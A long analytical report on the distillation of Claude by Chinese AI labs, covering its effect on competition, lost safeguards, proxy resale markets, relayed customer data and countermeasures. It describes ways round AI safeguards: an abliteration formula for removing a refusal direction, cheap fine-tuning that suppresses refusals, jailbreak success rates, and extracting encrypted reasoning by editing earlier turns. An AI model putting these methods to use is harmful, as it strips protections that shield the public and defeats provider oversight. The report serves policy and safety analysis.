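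The same calculation shows why supporters of export controls worry. A threefold gain in productivity would be worth as much to a Chinese lab as three times as many chips, which no American government would knowingly let it buy. Even a gain of 50% would offset a substantial tightening of the controls. According to Epoch AI, however, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, said before the spring campaigns that the gap between the two countries might be widening.

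### Could dependence keep Chinese labs behind?

Kevin Xu argues in Interconnected that some distillation should be allowed. He reasons that a student model can't become more capable than its teacher, so a competitor that relies on distillation will stay behind. The weak Chinese market for training data fits this argument, since Chinese labs have less reason to pay local companies for better data as long as Claude's answers are cheap. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers similarly warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

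Xu also gives the main reply, which is that people build these models, and clever, hard-working people can outgrow their teachers whether or not the teaching continues. Labs can distill and invent at the same time. Moonshot worked on its own model design and ran extensive reinforcement learning in the same year Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude. Reinforcement learning can also take a model beyond the answers it first learned from, so the limit Xu describes applies to imitation alone.

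The argument is more convincing if the American aim is only to stay ahead. A lab that waits for each new Claude model before improving its own will rarely overtake Anthropic, but it may stay only three months behind. That lead is too short if American security depends on a lead of a year. Dependence also gives American companies some leverage, since they can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers, but they gradually lose it as Chinese labs learn to make their own training data.

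### Does a lead of months matter?

A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute says the gap between closed and open-weight models gives advance notice of when a capability will be available without closed models' protections. During that time, software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that a smaller gap gives them less time to prepare. If distillation took one month off a six-month lead, defenders would lose a sixth of that time. That loss would matter, although a hospital that takes years to replace old software would be unprotected either way.

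The military value of a few months is less clear. Armed forces usually take years to adopt new equipment, so a three-month difference between chatbots may disappear before they have tested and approved a system. Last year's American models may be good enough to help train the small, specialised models that Chinese military researchers have been developing. A short lead could matter more if a new model allowed a sudden advance, such as finding previously unknown flaws in an enemy's networks, and one side could use it immediately.

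The lead could also become more valuable if AI makes AI research much faster. A company with the best model could then use it to build the next one, and a rival three months behind would face a larger difference in ability. In April, Epoch AI described the effect on research as perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Progress may already be speeding up on the scores that Raschka uses. Claude Fable 5.1 scored roughly 14 points higher than Fable 5, released 84 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 scored about 31 points higher than Fable 5.1 after another 69 days. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they show how the same lag in months can mean a larger gap in ability.

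A longer American lead would not prevent attacks that Chinese models can already carry out. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before they send them to users, and Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could work out from these fixes how to attack the browser. The model produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so Firefox users' protection from such attacks now depends on how quickly they receive each update.

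## Whether safeguards are lost in the copying

A student model that gains a teacher's abilities is more dangerous if it lacks the teacher's safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's protections. By September, it wrote that the protections "do not transfer", though it gave no measurements. Filters and account monitoring certainly do not transfer, because they are not part of the answers a distiller collects. Refusals are more complicated, because they are answers and a distiller may collect them.

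### What could be copied and what could not

Anthropic trains some safeguards into Claude's weights, such as declining harmful requests, and a student model could learn to reproduce those refusals like any other text. Other safeguards are outside the model. Separate programs called classifiers screen traffic and block some exchanges, and Anthropic also bans accounts and makes some users verify their identity. The student's developer would have to build its own versions of these.

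A developer can use monitoring, classifiers and bans on a chatbot it runs on its own servers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these all require control over access, so a developer can't apply them to everyone once it has published the weights. Refusal training remains, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

One way to do so is abliteration. Researchers compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and look for a direction, $\hat r$, that separates the two. They then remove that direction from the activations $h$:

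$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

A model stripped of the internal direction associated with refusal loses much of the signal that leads it to refuse, but keeps most of its other abilities. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that adds a multiple of this direction instead of removing it. A negative multiple suppresses refusals and a positive one makes them more common, and neither requires retraining. Fine-tuning can also suppress refusals. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers who fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in this way spent less than $500 on computing.

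### Why helpful answers teach few refusals

Supervised fine-tuning makes a student model more likely to produce text like its training examples. The campaigns Anthropic describes mostly collected Claude's answers to requests involving programming, data analysis, reasoning and the use of software tools, which Claude rarely has reason to refuse. If Claude declined one such request in 10,000, ten million exchanges would contain only 1,000 refusals, and a distiller that kept only correct solutions would discard those.

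The effect also depends on the student model. A base model has had no refusal training, so it has few safeguards to lose, and the finished model will refuse only what its developer later teaches it to refuse. A student that already declines harmful requests can lose some of that tendency, because every example trains it to answer.

A lab that wanted to copy Claude's refusals could send it harmful requests and keep the replies. DeepSeek did something similar when it had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers about politics. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid talking about dissidents clearly knows how to make a model decline a subject, so if that chatbot helps with hacking, the company can't easily blame a lack of refusals in Claude's answers.

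A student might also pick up caution from answers about something else, though the chance is small. In 2025, researchers found that a student fine-tuned on data from a teacher with altered behaviour could pick up that behaviour even when the data had nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. But this generally worked only when teacher and student shared a base model, and Qwen and Kimi have different base models from Claude.

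### Experiments on refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, deliberately tried to copy refusals. They sent 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three smaller models on its replies, adjusting about 0.5% of their weights. They then gave the smaller models 3,150 other harmful prompts and had GPT-4o judge the answers. On the same prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The table shows the smaller models' results and their scores on a test of school mathematics.

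| Student | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) | Mathematics before (%) | Mathematics after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 92.1 | 87.5 |

None of the students became safer, although their teacher was safer than any of them and the training data contained only its replies to harmful prompts. Gemma and Qwen became less safe in repeated runs, while Llama's change was small enough to be due to chance. Unsafe answers also rose by 1 to 8 percentage points in three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights.

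Zhang and colleagues partly blame the loss of safety on the way o1-mini refuses. Using another model to sort the replies, they classed 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or replies that played along with part of an unsafe role-play. A student model may learn from these to engage with a dangerous request without learning where o1-mini stops. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, the loss of safety shrank or reversed.

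The training also damaged abilities unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, so some of the lost caution was probably a side effect of crude fine-tuning. A company with more experience would mix in other data to prevent this.

The campaigns against Claude collected mostly harmless answers, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies a case closer to that. After distillation on harmless tasks, student models from several families did better at the tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each prompt in training, made this loss of safeguards worse. These experiments also adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a developer retrains the whole model.

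Distillation can make a model's behaviour worse in some ways and better in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-following models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models had a toxicity rate of 20.3%, against 17.7% for the ordinary ones, and a stereotyping rate of 10.5%, against 4.9%. But they were much better at protecting private information. In one test designed to make the models leak it, the distilled models' leak rate was 49.7%, against 96.5% for the ordinary ones.

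Distillation can even add refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that had been steered to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The teacher's students became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so a rival lab couldn't steer Claude, but it could steer its own model and use that as the teacher.

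No published experiment seems to test the case in dispute. Researchers would need to train a large model on millions of a closed model's programming and reasoning answers, measure its refusals before and after, and do the same with a second copy trained on similar answers from people or an open-weight model. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether Claude's answers are worse for safety than other training data. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that harmless data written by people can also weaken refusals.

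Safeguards can be lost even when the teacher's owner agrees to the copying. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which training a model to match a teacher's probabilities harmed safety about 50% more than training it on the teacher's text. Only Anthropic can use the first method on Claude. A company that distils its own model therefore faces the same problem and has to repeat some of the safety training. Anthropic's February wording fits this evidence well, but its September wording is too strong for refusals, which can transfer if a developer makes the effort.

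### How safe the released models are

Government testers have assessed the finished Chinese models, including any safety training their developers added. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that Zhipu released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software when CAISI didn't say the purpose was malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

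GLM-5.2 was therefore far from having no safeguards. The comparison with American models also partly reflects filters, because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without any that Zhipu might use on its own service, but tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. The comparison fairly shows what the public can get from each model, but not whose refusal training is better. The results are also weak evidence about Claude's influence, because Anthropic dates its main evidence against Zhipu to June and July, too late for most of GLM-5.2's training.

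Other tests found weaker protection. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or break into a simulated network. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. According to Just Security, another DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and internet fraud. An evaluation quoted by Nexairi Mentis found that Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did.

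The sharpest dispute is about GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu told reporters that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason. Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) replied in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model lacked "meaningful safeguards". Simple techniques got past its protections in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

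Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but its result is believable because AISI and CAISI found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. None of these tests shows that distillation caused the weaknesses. A developer that does little safety work will release a weakly protected model whether it trained on Claude's answers, an open-weight model's answers, or no other model's answers.

### Zhipu and the teacher's filters

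A teacher's filters can still limit what a student learns, because a distiller can't collect answers the filters block. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable. Anthropic says Fable's filters spoiled so much of this work that Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

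Anthropic doesn't say how it knows the employees' reasons, and the account makes its newest product look good. If the account is accurate, the main effect of strong filters on one model was to push Zhipu to models with weaker ones. A distiller looking for a dangerous skill needs only one capable model that will demonstrate it, so even the most careful company can't prevent the transfer alone.

Filters may also explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking despite doing well on general tests. In CAISI and AISI's tests, it failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that K3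 was a few months behind in a skill that was improving very quickly. Either way, the weakness didn't last, and by October K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than K3.

Filters can't keep an answer out of a distiller's data unless they block it. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and says its biology filter let most of the work proceed. Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from investigating new molecules. A distiller could collect similar answers without bypassing any safeguards.

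### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Unlike Zhipu, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from its practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

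Moonshot also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash 85.7%. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from just above V4.1-Flash to just below it, so on this test Moonshot did what it said it would.

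Yet K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. A model that is very good at programming will be fairly good at exploiting programs, and Moonshot can't remove one skill entirely without harming the other. According to Constantin, Moonshot says the released model is still behind the best closed models.

Leaving material out of training is harder to undo than refusal training. Someone who abliterates K3.1 Pro gets a model that will attempt any attack but still lacks the skill Moonshot never taught it. To add that skill, they would need suitable data, practice tasks and enough chips to train a model with almost 3 trillion parameters. A well-funded group could do it, perhaps starting from the public vulnerability datasets that Zhipu used, but a lone criminal probably couldn't.

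Moonshot may have had other motives for removing hacking material from its training data, since Washington had accused it of distillation in July and China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the release. Whatever its reasons, the decision shows that the student's developer can influence how dangerous the model becomes. Anthropic accuses both Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude, but Moonshot removed hacking material a few months after Zhipu had sought it.

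### What a distilled model adds to those already available

The marginal risk of a model is the harm people can do with it beyond what they could do anyway. Sokhansanj assesses the marginal risk of distillation by asking whether existing open-weight models would provide the same uplift. If a criminal has already downloaded GLM-5.2 and removed its refusals, a second model that is equally good at hacking but never refuses would save the next criminal some work and perhaps a few hundred dollars.

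This makes the argument about lost safeguards much less important for open-weight models. Even if Kimi K3 had copied Claude's refusals perfectly, anyone with the weights and some skill could have removed them. The risk depends on how capable the model is and whether its developer publishes it. Losing refusals matters more for a chatbot that a company keeps on its own servers, because most users couldn't have removed them themselves.

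People also misuse models that have safeguards. Anthropic says that suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group used Claude in a series of data thefts, and that one attacker worked for about three weeks with an API key stolen from a victim. But Anthropic eventually stopped these people, which it couldn't have done if they had been running Kimi on their own machines. It found no such attacks using Fable or Mythos.

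The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that a better open-weight model makes new capabilities available to everyone. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out on 16 June. On AISI's simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps, it reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July, averaged step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no one defending it, so real companies would be harder to attack. Still, a criminal can do things with K3 that they could not do with GLM-5.2, even after removing GLM-5.2's safeguards.

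Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide how much has changed. K3.1 Pro seems to add little because V4.1-Flash was already slightly better at hacking, but V4.1-Flash comes from DeepSeek, which Anthropic and OpenAI also accuse of distillation. If the existing models owe some of their ability to distillation, the right baseline for judging it is the best open-weight model that would exist if nobody had distilled American models without permission.

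Nobody knows how good that model would be, but Raschka's December figures give a rough idea. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, the best one left would be about 84 days further behind. Distillation accounts for only part of the Chinese models' ability, so by this measure it has moved the best open-weight model forward by less than three months. The true figure could be higher, because some American developers build on Chinese models and would be further behind without them. It could also be different for hacking, which Raschka's index doesn't measure separately.

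A developer can't take those months back by withdrawing the model. AISI calls the risk from releasing a highly capable hacking model "persistent and irreversible", because copies remain on private machines where nobody can monitor them or update their safeguards. The copies are also cheap to use. AISI estimates that an attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore try about 70 times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus, although V4-Pro is much less likely to get far.

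Defenders can download the same models. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers use it to find the same ones.

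## Harm to account holders and to users whose data is passed on

The campaigns could have harmed people who had no part in them, whether or not Claude's answers improved Chinese models. Proxy services used stolen payment cards and API keys to get the answers. If Anthropic's account is right, two Chinese companies also sent their customers' documents and login credentials to an American company without telling the customers.

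### The trade in access

Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their models in China, but many Chinese programmers want them. In 2026, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk that proxy services were selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Separate businesses supply the accounts, run the services and resell access in smaller amounts, so the trade continues when Anthropic shuts down one of them.

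Part of the discount comes from breaking Anthropic's rules without theft, such as by splitting one subscription among several customers. Another part comes from stolen cards and keys, but Qian says it is difficult to verify how large that part is.

The owner of a stolen API key may be billed for the thief's use. At 21 to 53 cents per exchange, 10,000 exchanges would cost the owner roughly $2,100 to $5,300, unless the provider cancelled the charge. Thieves also use stolen keys for worse things than collecting training data. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a lone activist who used them to target European political parties. According to Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters member broke into a French retail chain during the three weeks he or she worked with a victim's key.

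The trade also harms the people whose identities it uses. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to lend their identities for account checks, and warns that criminals could later use the same faces to open fraudulent bank accounts. These people can't replace their faces the way a company can replace a stolen key within minutes. In an earlier trade of this kind, iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Qian relies partly on informal conversations and doesn't estimate how many people have been affected.

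The services also harm some of their own customers, in a way that has nothing to do with distillation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. The researchers tested three popular services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each reseller. Of the 24 models checked on these services, 11 failed a test designed to recognise a model from its answers. A failed test doesn't prove that the reseller meant to deceive anyone, but a customer who paid for Gemini and got a much weaker model has lost money either way.

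China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, has also warned about the trade. Its *“AI Transfer Stations”: Guard Against the Risks*, published on 8 June 2026, describes leaks of users' private information and the resale of their data. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), the ministry also said that some services store data without adequate encryption and some contain backdoors that could let an attacker steal accounts and spy on developers' devices. The ministry has its own reasons to keep Chinese users away from American models, but its warning came three months before Anthropic's September report and agrees with much of it.

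### Saved and resold transcripts

A proxy service can read and save everything that passes through it. When the customer is a programmer, that may include an employer's code, its error messages and the corrections that worked. Qian says several Chinese developers described the cheap access as a way to attract customers and the saved logs as the real source of profit. Some warned that criminals could use the logs for fraud or blackmail.

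When Qian wrote, nobody had verified that services were selling logs systematically. Collections of Claude's reasoning from unknown sources were circulating on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, but this showed only that someone had collected them. Anthropic has since named SenseTime as a buyer. That makes the trade more believable, but gives little indication of its size or how often buyers use the logs for training.

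Anthropic also says that people whose conversations are sold often don't know that anyone saved the conversations. Some never chose a proxy service, because the transcripts SenseTime bought included conversations from ordinary third-party applications. A person who pastes a contract into a writing app might not know that the app uses Claude or that the app's developer sells the conversation.

Uren, in Lawfare, calls the distillation campaigns "just an offshoot" of the wider market. That seems right about the market's origins, but distillers may now help support it. They buy access in very large quantities, and if they also buy logs, they help pay for the discounts that attract everyone else. Without distillers, prices would probably rise and some services would close. Programmers would still want Claude, though, so the theft of cards and keys would continue on a smaller scale.

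### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. These customers had avoided proxy services and gone directly to a Chinese company. The relayed requests averaged about 30,000 a day. Anthropic attributes an average of 250,000 exchanges a day to Moonshot over the summer, so if those ten days were typical, roughly an eighth of the exchanges were relayed requests.

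One of these customers uploaded surveillance records of a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The records included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Anthropic thinks this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. Another customer, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

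Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used its models through programming tools. One was an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. The operator's requests contained live credentials for a Russian government database. Another customer worked for a Chinese technology company and was analysing internal documents, including the full specifications and strategic aims of its flagship AI programme. Anthropic says DeepSeek also relayed requests from engineers working on a case management system for a Chinese city's police. The system included a tool for comparing people's movements with police records.

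Xiaomi's own models answered its customers, but the company later replayed their conversations through Claude. The conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many came through services that Americans and Europeans commonly use, although Anthropic has no indication that they exposed any American's data.

Customers who asked for Kimi and got Claude Opus were harmed because they couldn't decide who received their data, though the answers they got may well have been better. Moonshot sent the requests through a network of proxy accounts, so whoever ran the network may also have been able to read and save them. If a request contained a working password, an anonymous reseller is probably a more worrying recipient for the password's owner than Anthropic.

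Moonshot and DeepSeek have not given their side. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* ("Kimi accused of having Claude answer for it, raising doubts about Chinese AI's independence"; 林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), neither company had commented publicly twelve days after Anthropic published its report. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* ("Media: China investigates DeepSeek and Moonshot over data security"; Sputnik, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry asked the United States to stop making false accusations, but its spokesperson was responding to the American agencies on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published the claim about relayed requests.

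Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told customers that it might pass on their requests. If Moonshot told them clearly, Anthropic's charge of deception would mostly fail, though the Chengdu resident in the surveillance footage would still have had no say.

### Exposure in both directions

In these cases, Chinese companies sent Chinese military, police and company data, along with the keys to a Russian government database, to an American company that shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". American intelligence agencies might benefit from this. American officials usually describe distillation as a flow of valuable information in the other direction, from the United States to China.

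The Chinese government seems to regard it as a security problem. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator had already included DeepSeek in a wider inquiry into AI applications, with first results in July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports that officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) ("Storm in China") reports that the authorities are examining whether anyone broke China's rules on transferring data. Rahmoune's *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (2026) ("AI: in China, DeepSeek and Moonshot face an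 investigation") reports that other Chinese AI companies have begun checking their own practices.

The regulator had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. News of the investigation comes mainly from The Information's unnamed sources, so the many articles about it provide little independent confirmation. The investigation doesn't prove that Anthropic's claims are true, but the regulator apparently found them credible enough to question people about.

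According to Stan, the Chinese regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named but then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, even though Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest. Anthropic doesn't accuse Alibaba of relaying customers' requests. The regulator therefore seems to care about Chinese data leaving the country, not about how many answers the companies obtained from Claude.

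Western users are exposed too. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it stores customers' data in China. A European who accepted this policy would not have expected a copy of their data to go to San Francisco as well.

The examples also show how closely a provider can read its users' traffic. Anthropic knew where the cameras stood, what the police software did and that the Russian credentials still worked. In a separate investigation, it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects. It expects AI companies to keep learning things about threats that "even governments" don't know. Anthropic's staff don't necessarily read every conversation, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data. But any organisation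 that sends secrets to a chatbot under ordinary terms has to trust the company behind it, whether or not anyone is distilling the model.

### Which harms distillation causes

| Harm | Who suffers | Would it continue without distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen cards and API keys | Their owners | Yes, probably on a smaller scale |
| Misused identities | The people identified | Yes, probably on a smaller scale |
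| Weaker models sold as better ones | Proxy customers | Yes |
| Dangerous users hidden from the provider | The public | Yes |
| Saved and resold transcripts | Users of proxies and some apps | Partly, since fraudsters could also use them |
| Relayed and replayed requests | The Chinese companies' customers and people in their data | Mostly not |

Stealing an API key, exposing a live password and reselling private conversations all breach confidentiality, so they are security harms in the ordinary sense. Selling a weak model as Gemini is consumer fraud, and becomes a safety problem only if someone relies on the answers for something important, such as medical advice.

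The most serious harm from proxy services may be that they hide who is using a model. One reseller that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The work could help weaken such viruses or make them more dangerous, and Anthropic couldn't easily tell who the customer was. Distillers may help keep such resellers in business, though they didn't cause this problem.

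Relaying and replaying customers' requests are much more closely connected to distillation. Developers need realistic questions as well as good answers, and their customers supply the questions for free. Moonshot could have had another reason to relay requests, such as a shortage of chips, but Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Xiaomi had already answered its customers when it replayed their conversations, so training is the only obvious reason for replaying them.

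### The laws that already apply

American law covers the thefts well. Federal law on access device fraud forbids using stolen card numbers or other codes that give access to an account to obtain something of value. Using a real person's identity in such a crime can add two years in prison. Wire fraud law may also apply to invented identities, and computer fraud law to the stolen keys. Prosecutors can charge all of this without a new offence for distillation, but they have to reach the people responsible, many of whom are probably abroad.

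CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's view that the labs' handling of user data was "likely inconsistent with privacy laws". Anthropic doesn't name the laws, but several could apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people who will receive their personal data, and applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a person's separate consent before a company sends their data abroad, and its Data Security Law restricts exports of data that the state considers important. The Data Security Law matters for the surveillance footage and the state-owned company's code because privacy law protects people, not institutions.

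The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a 2024 law bars data brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data, including private communications, to companies controlled from China. That law covers only brokers that did not collect the data directly from those people, so it might apply to a vendor that bought chat logs from an app and sold them to SenseTime, but not to an app that sold its own users' conversations.

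Enforcement across borders is difficult. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but a European fine is hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe. According to Stan, the Cyberspace Administration of China can order a product withdrawn without going to court, so it could probably act faster than any American or European authority to stop Moonshot and DeepSeek from relaying requests.

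## What the countermeasures achieve and what they cost

Anthropic and OpenAI can close an account or change what their models reveal without waiting for a court or regulator. In autumn 2026, both companies published figures on how well their defences work. Governments have moved more slowly, and most American measures against distillation are still proposals or advice.

### Finding and checking accounts

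Distillers spread their requests over many accounts, so companies look for accounts that behave alike. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to compare each customer's usage with the price of the subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. OpenAI looks for similarities between accounts and bans related ones together. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article about the company's November document, reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

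A large number of bans may mean that detection works well, or that distillers can easily replace the accounts they lose. The American agencies say Chinese companies automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. The speed of bans is therefore more informative than their number, because an account that lasts two hours collects far fewer answers than one that lasts a month.

Honest customers sometimes look like distillers. For example, a programmer who subscribes on a Friday to finish a project by Monday also goes straight to the usage limit. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* recommends stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. These would burden students, researchers and new companies, who often have little time or money for them. The checks would also make borrowed identities more valuable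 to the agents who already collect them in poorer countries.

Since 20 November, businesses have needed OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models. An app that only uses GPT for one of its features doesn't need approval. Proxy services that run on false accounts are unlikely to apply, but OpenAI can now act against any unapproved reseller without proving that one of the reseller's customers is a distiller.

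### Hiding the reasoning

Both companies focus on protecting hidden reasoning, and both have tested how much worse a student model performs without it. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%.

OpenAI ran a similar test in which the teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. The teacher did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another copy on the full reasoning, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests with a limit of about 520,000 tokens.

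| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The student that saw the full reasoning did better on it, although the teacher's security work had been defensive. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that answers about permitted work can improve a dangerous skill, but defending software is much closer to attacking it than algebra is to biology.

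The advantage also depended on how many tokens the students could use to reason. With a limit of about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the other scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may reach the limit before it finishes.

Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a student model can still learn something from summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some defences that seem effective at first fail after further training.

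### Preventing edits to earlier turns

Companies can't simply keep all the reasoning on their own servers, because customers' software sends the whole conversation back to the API with every new request. That includes the model's earlier reasoning, which the companies encrypt so that only the model can read it. A distiller could get the model to decrypt its reasoning and print it by changing the earlier part of a conversation.

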